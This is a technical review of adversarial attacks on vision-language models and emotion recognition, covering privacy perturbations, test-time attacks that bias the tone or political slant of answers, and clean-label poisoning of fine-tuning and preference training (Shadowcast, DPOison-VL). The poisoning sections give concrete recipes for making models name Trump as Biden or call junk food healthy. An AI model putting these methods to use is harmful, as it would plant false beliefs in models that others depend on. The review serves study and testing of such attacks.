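A photograph posted today may go through a different classifier next year, so a tool that alters it to hide identity may stop working. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) showed in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* that Fawkes, one such tool released in July 2020, no longer worked against a recognition model released in March 2021. A developer could also train an existing model to resist Fawkes, using faces altered with the public tool.

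Fawkes poisons a model's training data, while the emotion attacks are test-time attacks. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues say test-time attacks favour the person using them, who can adapt to a fixed model. That advantage applies to live video, where the person can change the perturbation as the model changes. It disappears once someone copies a photograph, because the copy's pixels stay the same while classifiers improve.

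Recent work gives some evidence that perturbations can protect privacy against unknown classifiers. In *Invisible-Face*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested perturbations on commercial services from Baidu, Tencent, Aliyun and Face++. They counted an image as a success only if the service got gender, age and facial expression all wrong. They called their success rate moderate, though it was higher than that of the other perturbation methods they compared.

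They also report a combined score, the harmonic mean of the success rate and an image-quality score, which ranged from 0.59 to 0.66 across the services. Since image quality can't exceed 1, every service must have misread the expression at least 42% of the time, although it may have misread some of those faces even without the perturbation.

Hiding a person's identity doesn't automatically hide other facial attributes. When Yang and colleagues tested eight existing identity-hiding tools on facial attributes, the tools succeeded less than 3% of the time. In tests on gender, age and race, Invisible-Face lost only about 10% of its effectiveness after denoising, and still succeeded 69.7% of the time after software filled in parts of the image. Retraining the classifier on protected faces would have been a harder challenge, but neither test included it.

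Ordinary image handling can also remove protection. In *Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?*, Sun, Lan and colleagues (2026) studied perturbations meant to block unwanted image editing and talking-face videos. They compressed portraits as JPEGs and then halved their width and height. This made edits of portraits protected with DF-RAP much more similar to edits of unprotected ones, raising SSIM from 0.51 to 0.88. FaceLock lost less of its effect, with SSIM rising from 0.52 to 0.60. The study did not test emotion classifiers, but photographs of faces go through the same processing. Filters might survive it better than fine noise because they change broad areas of colour and brightness.

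Very small perturbations may be lost when the image is saved. *Defending emotional privacy with adversarial machine learning for social good* chains several attacks and reports that the fooling rate rises by 48% with each stage, at an epsilon of 0.0001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is about a fortieth of the step between adjacent brightness levels in an ordinary image file. A pixel would need around 20 such changes in the same direction for the difference to remain after rounding.

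Some research on privacy in emotion recognition protects people's identity or data without hiding their emotions. Xu, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues (2025), in *Facial Expression Recognition with Controlled Privacy Preservation and Feature Compensation*, remove identity while keeping the expression readable. Cha, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Encrypted Emotion Recognition Using Homomorphic Encryption*, run recognition on encrypted data, partly because of concerns about workplace surveillance. Encryption can protect the data from misuse, but it requires the operator's cooperation and doesn't stop the system from recognising emotions.

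*Adversarial Machine Learning for Emotional Privacy* (Low, 2025) extends reusable perturbations to systems that combine text, images and video, and reports that they transfer. To find out whether a tool that adds such perturbations gives lasting protection, a tester can apply it to labelled faces, train a new classifier on the altered and original versions with the correct emotions, and test that classifier on altered faces of people who weren't in the training set. The test should include compressed and resized copies. If accuracy returns to nearly its level on clean faces, the tool offers little protection for photographs that are already online.

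## Tracing how an altered image changes later answers, tone and judgments of emotion

People often ask a vision-language model several questions about one photograph, such as what a person is holding and how they seem to feel. The model answers every question from the same visual tokens, so one perturbation can make several answers wrong. How many answers it affects depends largely on what the attacker optimised.

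### From one embedding to many answers

The $i$-th answer in a conversation about a perturbed photograph is

$$\text{answer}_i = g\big(f_A(f_V(x+\delta)),\; q_i,\; h_i\big)$$

Here $f_V$ is the image encoder, $f_A$ the connecting network, $g$ the language model, $q_i$ the question and $h_i$ the conversation so far. Only $q_i$ and $h_i$ change between questions, so a model that captions a kitchen as a beach may also deny that the image contains a stove.

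The error can also spread through the conversation history $h_i$. A false caption stays in the history, so it can mislead later answers even if someone replaces the image with a clean copy. If a developer saves the caption as training data, the error can also reach other models.

An attacker can cause such errors with access to the encoder alone. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) illustrates a targeted version, which makes a model describe a military tank as an ambulance. *VEAttack*, by Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025), is untargeted. It uses PGD to push each photograph's patch embeddings away from their clean values, without using a caption, question or label. They report that budgets of 2/255 and 4/255 reduced captioning scores by up to 94.5% and question-answering accuracy by up to 75.7%, relative to clean images.

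They also proved that a linear connecting layer can't completely absorb the change, provided its smallest singular value $\sigma_{\min}$ is above zero:

$$\|\Delta z_m\| \ge \sigma_{\min}\,\|\Delta z_v\|$$

Here $\Delta z_v$ is the change in the encoder's output, $\Delta z_m$ is the change in what the language model receives, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest factor by which the layer stretches any vector. If the encoder's output changes by 10 and $\sigma_{\min}$ is 0.2, the language model's input changes by at least 2. The proof doesn't directly cover LLaVA-1.5, one of the tested models, because its connecting network has two layers. A changed input also doesn't guarantee a wrong answer, as the failed "coconut" attacks showed.

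Attacks on a particular sentence spread less well to other answers. Mei and colleagues found that images optimised to spoil captions with perturbations of 4/255 did little damage to question answering, and vice versa. A sentence attack may exploit how the language model responds to one instruction and leave much of the other visual information usable. A tester who finds a false caption therefore still has to check the answers to other questions.

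An attacker can choose which questions fail. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Who Can See Through You?*, designed a perturbation to protect people whose photographs reveal private attributes. They optimized it to make refusals such as "Unknown" more likely for private questions and less likely for ordinary ones. On InstructBLIP, it cut the share of private questions answered from 93.6% to 13.6%, and the share of ordinary questions answered from 97.0% to 94.7%. These rates don't measure whether the answers were correct. The reported image quality corresponds to a typical change of 4 to 5 levels per pixel value.

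### Trying classification attacks on captions and questions

A perturbation computed for classification can also damage captions and answers, but usually less. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, compared reusable patterns on both kinds of task. Some, including Meta-UAP, came from ordinary image classifiers. Their own pattern, X-Transfer, moves each image's embedding away from its clean value. It had a budget of 12/255 and used up to 64 CLIP encoders as surrogates, none of which were among the encoders tested.

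Meta-UAP lowered CLIP encoders' image classification accuracy by an average of 50.8% and X-Transfer by 75.6%, relative to clean images. The table gives the relative fall in scores when the researchers added the same patterns to images shown to four vision-language models. OK-VQA contains questions that need outside knowledge, and VizWiz contains photographs and questions from blind people.

| Model | Pattern | COCO captions | OK-VQA | VizWiz |
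|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo-3B | Meta-UAP | 19.2% | 12.0% | 23.8% |
| OpenFlamingo-3B | X-Transfer | 53.3% | 28.3% | 41.7% |
| LLaVA-7B | Meta-UAP | 11.1% | 9.5% | 24.2% |
| LLaVA-7B | X-Transfer | 29.6% | 31.5% | 40.3% |
| MiniGPT-4 | Meta-UAP | 11.1% | 4.0% | 6.6% |
| MiniGPT-4 | X-Transfer | 28.6% | 17.6% | 4.0% |
| BLIP-2 | Meta-UAP | 10.3% | 13.8% | 30.0% |
| BLIP-2 | X-Transfer | 64.1% | 53.7% | 67.3% |

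The classifier pattern transferred, but it lowered captioning scores by only 10% to 19%. X-Transfer did more damage in nearly every test, though not always to a similar degree across tasks. On MiniGPT-4, it lowered captioning scores by 29% but VizWiz accuracy by only 4%.

*Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) uses the classifier ResNet-50 to compute a separate perturbation for each image. It then tests twelve vision-language models on naming the main object, and reports that its method improves transfer to both open and closed models. It also tests captions, using GPT-4o to judge how much their meaning has changed.

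Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Wearable Logo, Silent Hijack*, tested whether an attacker's target object carries over from one task to another. They optimised the colours and position of a logo until CLIP classified the image as the target, then showed the same images to six vision-language models. In visible-light images, the models described the target as a real object in 30% of captions and 23% of answers to object-recognition questions. The judge was told to distinguish objects in the scene from printed designs.

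The logo is plainly visible, so these rates can't be compared with attacks at 8/255. Some of the damage came from covering part of the image. On InstructBLIP, the logo lowered the caption score by 14.6 points and a random patch by 11.7. On LLaVA-1.5, the logo lowered it by 14.2 points and a random patch by only 2.1. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on general questions fell by only 4.4 points, perhaps because many of those questions concerned details that the logo didn't affect.

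Fang, Fang and Wang (2026), in *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models*, report much more uniform failure across tasks. Their attack on LLaVA with COCO photographs succeeded 88% of the time for classification, 90% for captioning, and 86% and 90% for two kinds of question. However, the attack changes the prompt as well as the image, and the "success" rate on clean inputs was already 32% to 42%. For three of the four models on COCO, the attack also beats one rival method by exactly 5 percentage points and another by exactly 8 on every task. Separate experiments would be very unlikely to produce this pattern, so the results are poor evidence that tasks fail together.

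Testers can't tell from even reliable averages for each task whether the same images fail on both. Suppose a perturbation spoils 50% of captions and 40% of answers. Both would be wrong on 20% of images if the failures were independent, but on 40% if every image with a wrong answer also had a wrong caption. Testers should record all the results for each image and count the joint failures.

### Keeping the subject but changing the tone

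A false caption may give an attack away, because the user can see that it doesn't match the photograph. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, looked for perturbations that change the tone or political slant of a model's answer but keep it relevant to the image. In one example, a user asks whether a share-price chart suggests buying the stock, and the perturbation determines whether the answer is optimistic or pessimistic.

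For each image, the researchers had ChatGPT write 100 questions and answer them with the chosen slant. They used 40% of the pairs to compute the perturbation and kept 60% for testing. PGD then searched for one perturbation that made the slanted answers likely across many questions:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \sum_i -\log P\big(y_i^{(z)} \mid x+\delta,\, q_i\big)$$

Here $q_i$ is a question and $y_i^{(z)}$ is an answer to it with slant $z$. The target answers discuss the actual image, so the perturbation is less likely to erase the image's content and works like a hidden instruction about how to answer.

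The default attack used a perturbation budget of 32/255, four times the common 8/255, and 2,000 steps. The tests covered 15 images and three open models. A sentiment classifier trained on tweets rated the tone of answers as positive, negative or neutral, and ChatGPT judged their political bias. The table gives the share of answers with the desired slant for clean images, clean images with an explicit text instruction, and perturbed images.

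| Model | Slant | Clean image | Text instruction | Perturbed image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | Positive | 18% | 61% | 44% |
| MiniGPT-4 | Negative | 16% | 16% | 33% |
| MiniGPT-4 | Republican | 0% | 22% | 45% |
| LLaVA | Positive | 13% | 68% | 41% |
| LLaVA | Negative | 3% | 25% | 5% |
| LLaVA | Republican | 0% | 27% | 18% |
| InstructBLIP | Positive | 11% | 36% | 43% |
| InstructBLIP | Negative | 26% | 2% | 18% |
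| InstructBLIP | Republican | 0% | 13% | 27% |

The attack made answers more positive on all three models. Attempts to make answers more negative worked only on MiniGPT-4. They barely changed LLaVA's answers, and InstructBLIP gave negative answers less often. The paper describes its results as comparable to those of text instructions, which overstates the attack's success at making LLaVA's answers negative. The attack could also make the models answer in Spanish, which MiniGPT-4 did 80% of the time, LLaVA 21% and InstructBLIP 37%.

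To check faithfulness, the researchers had ChatGPT judge the answers, and it rated about 96% relevant to both the question and the labelled object in the image. When asked whether the label described the image, the attacked models answered yes nearly as often for perturbed images as for clean ones. The rates were 67% compared with 69% for MiniGPT-4, 96% with 100% for LLaVA, and 83% with 93% for InstructBLIP. Images from an earlier attack designed to produce harmful text yielded no relevant answers. This is good evidence that the slanted answers stayed on topic, but a relevant answer can still get details wrong.

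The image-similarity results are weaker. On MiniGPT-4, the average similarity between the clean and perturbed embeddings was 0.58. This was closer to the score for unrelated images (0.54) than to the score for ordinary edits such as flips and blurring (0.69). The perturbed images' structural similarity (SSIM) to the originals was only about 0.35, so a person might well notice the noise.

Smaller changes had less effect. At 16/255 on MiniGPT-4, 26% of answers were positive and 27% negative. The paper gives two rates of positive answers for clean images, 8% and 18%, so positive answers rose by either 18 or 8 percentage points. A separate test that limited the perturbation's overall length to 6 produced 25% positive and 20% negative answers. That limit allows a typical change of about 4 levels if the image is 224 × 224 with pixel values from 0 to 1. The paper has no result at 8/255.

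Perturbations computed on MiniGPT-4 raised the share of positive answers from 13% to 47% on LLaVA and from 11% to 31% on InstructBLIP. These rates somewhat overstate the typical effect, because they reflect only the most successful of ten saved versions of each perturbation. On GPT-4o, positive answers fell from 28% to 23% and negative ones rose only from 5% to 6%. For the original attack on MiniGPT-4, JPEG compression returned the rates to roughly those for unaltered images.

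### Making the next word less certain

Hoscilowicz and Janicki (2025), in *Adversarial Confusion Attack*, don't aim for a particular answer. Their attack makes the model less certain of the first word of its response, by raising the entropy of the probabilities for that word:

$$H(p) = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

The sum covers the 50 most likely tokens. With natural logarithms, a model that gives one token a 95% probability and another 5% has an entropy of 0.2, while 50 equally likely tokens give 3.9. PGD raises the average entropy across several open models, on the theory that an uncertain first word can make the rest of the response go wrong.

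Hoscilowicz and Janicki describe five kinds of failure: claiming not to see an image, giving a vague or partly wrong description, switching language, confidently inventing objects, and collapsing into repetition. They altered a screenshot of a web page and reported the resulting entropy as a multiple of the entropy for the clean image or for one with random noise, whichever was higher.

Only the tests with an epsilon of 0.01 (about 2.6/255) used a small perturbation budget. With full access to the models, the best setting raised entropy by an average factor of 2.3, from 1.3 on LLaVA-1.6 to 3.2 on Qwen3-VL. On open models not used in the optimisation, the factor was only about 1.1. Every closed model still described the web page accurately.

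All the successful attacks on closed models set no limit on pixel changes, so the attacker could replace the screenshot with noise. GPT-5.1, o3, GPT-4o and Nova Pro then invented scenes, Grok 4 refused to answer, and Gemini 3.0 identified the image as noise. A separate test on open models also set no limit on pixel changes, but altered only a square covering about 9% of the page. This raised entropy by a factor of 3.1.

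Entropy can rise while the description stays accurate. If "The", "This", "A" and "An" are equally likely first words, the entropy is 1.4, yet each can begin a correct caption. Clean images had an entropy below 0.6, so multiplying it by 2.3 gives at most about 1.4. The descriptions in the small-budget result could therefore still be accurate, and a tester would need to read the full responses to check.

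Testers also need to measure how much invented content a model produces without an attack. In *Mirage in the Eyes* (2025), a perturbation designed to cause invented content raised the share of sentences containing it in InstructBLIP's descriptions from 62.9% to 68.4%.

### Asking how a person feels

No published study appears to have tested whether small pixel changes alter a vision-language model's answer about how a person in a photograph feels. The closest experiments target dedicated emotion classifiers, the objects named in captions, or the tone of answers. Their results make it likely that an attack on emotion judgments would work, but don't show how often.

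If the attacker has the model's weights, the attack should be at least as easy as forcing a false caption, because often only one word has to change. If a model begins "The woman looks" and gives "happy" a probability of 70% and "sad" 5%, the attacker has to close a score gap of ln(70/5), or about 2.6, at a single position. The VMA attack can make open models produce whole sentences of the attacker's choosing with small perturbations.

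Some evidence suggests that models' judgments of emotion are easy to disrupt. *Reading Smiles* (2025) found that the performance of vision-language models on AffectNet faces shifted consistently with whether the person's teeth were visible. GPT-4o's explanations of its ratings relied heavily on eyebrow position, although a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached the answer. A perturbation might therefore change a judgment by disturbing only a few facial cues. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026) found, using white-box PGD, that the visual features used to tell similar categories apart were more fragile than those used for general recognition. Telling a sad face from a neutral one is probably a comparable task.

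An attacker may not need to alter the face, because a model can also use the setting to judge emotion. A perturbation that makes the model mistake a birthday party for a funeral could change its answer from "happy" to "grieving". This is also an inference, which testers could check by perturbing only the background.

The wording of the prompt also affects the answer. *Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Emotion Recognition* (2025) asked models which emotion an image evokes, and told some of them to adopt a negative persona. Those models then put nearly all the images in negative categories, most often sadness. The text caused that change, so a test of pixel changes has to keep the prompt fixed.

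The sentiment results from *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* don't show whether an altered image makes the model misread facial emotion. A sentiment classifier would probably score "The man looks angry" as negative even if the man is angry and the answer is neutral in tone. A rise in negative answers could mean that the model misread a face, described it more negatively, or both.

A direct test could use faces whose emotion several annotators agreed on. For each face, the tester would ask the model for a description, the answer to a question about an object, and one emotion from a fixed list. The tester would repeat these questions for the clean image, for versions attacked at strengths of 4/255 and 8/255, and for versions with random noise of the same strengths. The attacks should include an untargeted one on the encoder and a targeted one on the emotion word. The tester should especially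 count cases in which the description stays correct but the chosen emotion changes, because a reviewer who checks only the caption would miss them.

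## Testing whether poisoned training images can change what a captioning model says

The attacks on captioning models described so far alter the photograph given to a trained model. Poisoning instead alters the training data, so the model can give a false answer about an unaltered photograph.

Two studies poisoned training data using images with small pixel changes, paired with truthful text. *Shadowcast* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) targeted ordinary fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example captions. *DPOison-VL* (Jian and Yang, 2026) targeted preference training, in which a model learns which of two responses is better. Both attacks made models identify Donald Trump as Joe Biden. Shadowcast's method mostly failed when Jian and Yang tried it in preference training.

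### How a true caption can teach a false one

Shadowcast uses feature collision, a technique that *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) introduced for image classifiers. The attacker slightly changes the pixels in a photograph of one subject until its embedding resembles that of another subject. A person still sees the original subject, and the caption still describes it correctly, but the model learns to connect that caption with the other subject's embedding.

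For each poisoned photograph $x_p$, Shadowcast solves

$$\min_{x_p} \|F(x_p)-F(x_o)\|_2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \|x_p-x_d\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

Here $F$ is the image encoder, $x_d$ is a photograph of the subject the attacker wants the model to name, and $x_o$ is a photograph of the subject the attacker wants it to misidentify. The calculation is almost the same as in an image-to-image transfer attack, but the attacker puts the result into a training set instead of giving it to a trained model.

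In the Trump-to-Biden test, the attack went as follows:

1. The researchers collected about 200 photographs of each man and paired them at random.
2. LLaVA-1.5 captioned each photograph of Biden, and GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote the caption to mention "Joe Biden". A caption such as "a man in a suit at a podium" would not have taught the model a name.
3. PGD ran for 2,000 steps on each photograph of Biden, with a budget of 8/255, to move its embedding towards that of the paired photograph of Trump.
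4. The researchers added some of the altered photographs and their captions to the training data and fine-tuned the model.
5. They showed the model new, unaltered photographs of Trump and asked, "Who is this person?"

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, and the encoder maps a photograph of Biden to (4, 1) and one of Trump to (1, 5). The distance between them is 5. After PGD, the photograph of Biden maps to (1.3, 4.6), which is 0.5 from the photograph of Trump. During training, the language model receives (1.3, 4.6) with a caption that names Biden. If a new photograph of Trump maps to (0.9, 4.8), the closest training example is the poisoned one, and the model outputs "Joe Biden".

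Poisoning works best if the encoder stays the same during training. Shafahi and colleagues froze every layer of a classifier except the last, and a single poisoned image caused the intended error in all 1,099 tests. This setting made the attack easier because the last layer had more trainable weights (2,048) than training images (1,801), so it could fit every image, including the poisoned one.

When Shafahi and colleagues let all the layers train, the network adjusted its early layers until the poison's embedding was back among those of its own class. They then needed about 50 poisons, each with a faint overlay of the target image, to reach success rates of up to 60%. *MetaPoison* (2020) used a different method to attack classifiers trained from scratch. Feature collision never succeeded on these classifiers because the attacker had no existing encoder to compute the collision with.

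LLaVA-1.5's standard fine-tuning keeps the encoder frozen, so Shadowcast attacked the model under conditions that suit feature collision. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) also describes feature collision as well suited to fine-tuning. Training the encoder too might weaken the attack, but Xu and colleagues did not test this.

### What 50 poisons achieved

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on 3,500 clean images with detailed descriptions, plus 5 to 200 poisoned images. They tested each task on 200 new photographs and counted a response as a success if it named the attacker's subject and not the real one.

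With 30 poisoned images, under 1% of the clean set, the attack's success rate exceeded 60%. With more than 50 (1.4%), it exceeded 95% for the Trump-to-Biden task and 80% for a second task, making the model mistake a car's check-engine light for a low-fuel light. Scores on two general question-answering benchmarks, VizWiz and GQA, hardly changed. Each poisoned image took about 86 seconds to compute on one graphics card, so an attacker could make 50 in a little over an hour.

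Shadowcast also worked with three different prompts for each task, none of which appeared in the fine-tuning data. Unlike many test-time attacks, it doesn't compute its perturbations for a particular question.

The number of poisoned images may be more informative than the 1.4% poison rate. In experiments on text models, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples in the training set, not their share of it. Those examples taught the models to respond to a trigger, so the result may not apply to Shadowcast. If it does, 50 poisoned images could be nearly as effective among 350,000 clean ones (a rate of 0.014%). Shadowcast always used 3,500 clean images, so its results can't show whether this is true.

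The number of clean photographs of the same subject probably matters too. Shadowcast's clean set was a general collection that may have contained few or no photographs identified as Trump. *DP^2-VL* (Miao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied a related problem, perturbing people's private photographs, again with a budget of 8/255, so that a model fine-tuned on them would fail to learn who the people were. When asked for a general description, the model revealed the person's identity in 94% of cases when no photographs were perturbed, 51% when four-fifths were, and 2% when all were.

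Their goal was to prevent learning rather than to teach a false name, but a minority of clean photographs undid much of the effect. A test of Shadowcast on a realistic dataset should therefore include different numbers of correctly captioned photographs of Trump.

### Calling junk food healthy

Xu and colleagues also tried what they call persuasion attacks, in which the model makes a misleading claim instead of giving a wrong name. In one task, they moved the embeddings of photographs of nutritious meals towards those of hamburgers and fries. The captions for these photographs praised the meals' vitamins and fibre. The other task linked children playing video games to captions about healthy outdoor activity.

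After training, the model described hamburgers and fries as healthy. Its explanations suggest that it often misread the photograph rather than defending fast food. It said one photograph of a hamburger and fries showed fresh vegetables, including broccoli. The video-game answers were more mixed. One described a girl playing with a toy car, while another recognised the video game but argued misleadingly that gaming improves coordination and reflexes.

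People rated the poisoned models' answers as coherent and mostly relevant to the photographs, though relevance fell slightly for junk food. They were told to ignore whether health claims were true. For video games, the model trained only on clean data already described the activity as healthy for about half of the photographs, so the attack caused only the increase above that share.

### Other encoders, cropping and compression

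An attacker may not know which encoder the developer will use. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) describes feature collision as reliable when the attacker has the developer's model, but less reliable when the attacker's feature extractor differs from the developer's.

Shadowcast still worked to some extent when the poisons were computed on a different model from the one being trained. Xu and colleagues computed poisons on InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-v2, then used them to train LLaVA-1.5. The attack's success rate fell, but it generally rose as more poisons were added. The exception was the junk-food task with poisons from MiniGPT-v2.

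Random resizing and cropping during training did not stop the attack on any of the four tasks, and the attack became stronger when the attacker applied the same changes while computing the poisons. The attack still worked on three tasks after JPEG compression of the whole training set, and simulating compression during the PGD steps improved most of the attack's results. The researchers tested no dedicated defence and list this as a limitation.

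### Poisoning a preference pair

Developers often follow fine-tuning with preference training. A preference pair consists of an image, a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of this training, the model learns to make the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely than they were at the start. Its loss for one pair is

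$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log \sigma(\beta m), \qquad m=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x,q)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x,q)}$$

Here $x$ is the image, $q$ the prompt, $y^+$ the chosen response and $y^-$ the rejected one. The model in training gives a response with probability $\pi_\theta$, and a frozen copy of the starting model gives it with probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The parameter $\beta$ sets how strongly the difference counts, and the function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The two models are identical at the start, so $m$ is 0. If training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, $m$ rises to ln 4, or about 1.4.

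A poisoned pair in DPOison-VL might contain a photograph of Biden, the question "Who is this person?", a chosen response that names Biden and a rejected response that names Trump. A reviewer would agree with the preference. The attacker changes only the pixels, by up to 8/255. After training on enough of these pairs, the model names Biden when given an ordinary photograph of Trump.

The attacker measures progress with a preference margin $T$, averaged over a set of $M$ photographs of Trump:

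$$T(\theta)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{t=1}^{M}\big[s_\theta^{\text{corr}}(t)-s_\theta^{\text{adv}}(t)\big]$$

For each photograph, $s_\theta^{\text{corr}}$ is the log-probability of the correct response and $s_\theta^{\text{adv}}$ that of the false one, both divided by the length of the response. A negative margin means that the model prefers the false response on average. The attacker wants

$$\min_{\Delta}\; T\big(\theta^*(\Delta)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(\Delta)=\arg\min_\theta \sum_{z \,\in\, D \,\cup\, P_\Delta} L_{\text{DPO}}(z;\theta)$$

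$\Delta$ is the set of all perturbations, $D$ the clean pairs and $P_\Delta$ the poisoned ones. The objective has two levels. At the lower level, the developer trains the model on all the pairs in the usual way. At the upper level, the attacker looks for perturbations that make this training produce a model that is more likely to give the false answer than the correct one.

### A shortcut through one training step

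Solving the two-level problem exactly would mean retraining the model after every small change to the images. Jian and Yang instead consider a single training step from the starting weights $\theta_0$, which changes the margin by approximately

$$T(\theta')-T(\theta_0) \approx -\eta\, g_t^\top (g_c+g_p)$$

The learning rate is $\eta$, and $g_t$ is the gradient of the margin with respect to the weights. The training loss has gradient $g_c$ on the clean pairs and $g_p$ on the poisoned ones. The attacker can change only $g_p$, so they adjust the pixels to align $g_p$ with $g_t$, as measured by cosine similarity. Researchers had already used this approach, called gradient matching, to poison image classifiers.

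Suppose the model has two weights and $g_t$ is (3, 4). If a clean photograph of Biden gives a training gradient of (4, −3), the dot product is 0 and the step leaves the margin unchanged. If a perturbation changes that gradient to (4, 3), the dot product becomes 24 and the cosine similarity becomes 0.96. With a learning rate of 0.01, the step then lowers the margin by about 0.24.

This method only requires that training on the photograph of Biden change the weights in a harmful direction, whereas feature collision requires the photograph to have the embedding of a photograph of Trump. The calculation uses the gradients of the whole model, so the attacker needs the exact starting weights. An attacker using Shadowcast needs only the encoder.

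The attacker then chooses which poisons to use. Each pair $z$ gets a score for how much a small training step on it would lower the margin:

$$\psi(z)=g_t^\top \nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}}(z;\theta_0)$$

Cosine similarity does not measure the size of a gradient, so a well-aligned poison can still have little effect. The score accounts for size, and the attacker keeps the pairs with the highest scores.

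Jian and Yang also derive how many poisons would be enough to make the margin negative:

$$\rho > \frac{\kappa-\bar\psi_c}{\bar\psi_p-\kappa}$$

Here $\rho$ is the number of poisoned pairs divided by the number of clean ones, $\bar\psi_c$ and $\bar\psi_p$ are the average scores of the clean and poisoned pairs, and $\kappa$ is the average score needed to reverse the preference in the available training steps. If $\kappa$ is 0.2 and clean pairs average 0, a poison rate just above 2% is enough when poisoned pairs average 10.2, about 50 times $\kappa$. The proof assumes plain gradient descent on the full dataset, whereas the experiments used small batches and a variant of the Adam optimiser, so the formula is better for explaining the pattern than for predicting a particular rate.

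### What DPOison-VL achieved

The clean training set had 12,283 preference pairs, so a poison rate of 2% meant about 246 poisoned pairs, and 5% meant about 614. Both numbers are much larger than the 50 poisons in Shadowcast's main result, although the percentages look similar. The poisons came from only 232 to 277 photographs per task, so the same photograph could appear in several pairs.

The table shows the share of 200 test photographs for which Qwen3-VL-2B gave the false answer, averaged over three training runs. The poison rate was 2% for the first two tasks and 5% for the third.

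| Training data | Trump called Biden | Red light called green | Red car called blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pairs only | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Random perturbations | 2.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Feature collision | 12.5% | 2.2% | 1.8% |
| DPOison-VL, poisons chosen at random | 74.2% | 91.8% | 59.5% |
| DPOison-VL, highest-scoring poisons | 79.8% | 98.0% | 66.5% |
| Swapped preferences, no perturbation | 83.8% | 98.5% | 64.0% |

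Random perturbations had almost no effect, so the true preferences alone did not cause the errors. Choosing the highest-scoring poisons added 6 to 7 percentage points. On the car task, the attacker needed more than half of the 1,090 candidates to reach a 5% rate, which left little room to be selective.

In the last row, the attacker used ordinary photographs of Trump, red lights and red cars, and openly marked the false answer as the better one. DPOison-VL did about as well with preferences that a reviewer would approve.

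The poisoned model still answered correctly for 86.0% of photographs of Biden, 97.2% of green lights and 97.8% of blue cars. These figures don't establish that the attack is narrow, though Jian and Yang treat them as evidence that it is. A model that called every traffic light green would also get nearly all the green lights right, and this one called 98.0% of red lights green. Neither study reports whether its poisoned model also called other politicians Biden. Tests with photographs of other people, yellow lights and cars of other colours would show whether the error is limited to the intended target.

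Larger models were not always safer. At a 5% poison rate, Qwen3-VL-8B called red cars blue in 86.0% of cases, compared with 66.5% for the 2B model. On the junk-food task from Shadowcast, the attack at a 2% poison rate succeeded on 97.0% of photographs with Qwen3-VL-2B, 87.0% with Qwen3-VL-8B and 48.5% with InternVL3.5-8B. At 5%, the success rate for InternVL3.5-8B rose to 73.5%. The junk-food results don't include a model trained only on clean pairs, so the models might have given some of these answers without poisoning.

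### Why feature collision did badly

Jian and Yang suggest that feature collision failed because responses in preference training differ in subtler ways than class labels do. This can't be the whole reason, since Shadowcast had already succeeded with free-form answers. The choice of photographs doesn't explain the failure either, because the Trump-to-Biden task used Shadowcast's collection.

Swapping the preferences on a real photograph of Trump succeeded 83.8% of the time, while feature collision succeeded only 12.5% of the time. If feature collision had worked perfectly, the two attacks would have been nearly the same, because the language model would have received the embedding of a photograph of Trump along with a preference for "Biden" over "Trump". The altered photographs therefore probably still carried plenty of information about Biden.

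Qwen3-VL's design could be responsible. Unlike LLaVA-1.5, it has a mechanism, DeepStack, that carries features from other levels of the encoder besides the final output. If the attack matched only the final output, those features could still have shown Biden.

The colour tasks may also be harder because two photographs of cars can differ in the street, the weather and the camera angle as well as the colour. An attack that reduces the overall distance between their embeddings may use most of its small perturbation budget on the background.

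The baseline may also have been weaker than the original attack. Shadowcast used 2,000 PGD steps, while DPOison-VL used 200 for its own poisons and gives no separate settings for feature collision. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) found that poisoning results for image classifiers were highly sensitive to the test setup, so a difference in the number of steps could matter here.

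The low scores therefore don't refute Shadowcast's results in ordinary fine-tuning. Jian and Yang changed the training method, the model and the size of the dataset, and their learning rate was a tenth of Shadowcast's highest. A fair comparison would require running both attacks on the same model under both kinds of training, and reporting how close each poison came to its target at every level of the encoder that feeds the language model.

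### Attacking a different starting model

DPOison-VL is much weaker if the attacker guesses the wrong starting model. Jian and Yang computed poisons on Qwen3-VL-2B and used them to train three other models:

| Model trained on the poisons | Trump called Biden | Red light called green | Red car called blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 16.0% | 42.0% | 15.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 12.5% | 41.0% | 18.5% |
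| InternVL3.5-1B | 20.5% | 59.0% | 15.5% |

The same pairs without perturbations never caused more than 0.5% false answers, so the perturbations did transfer. The attack on Qwen3-VL-8B was much more effective with access to the model's weights. The model called red cars blue in 86.0% of cases when the attacker used those weights, but in only 15.0% with poisons from the smaller model.

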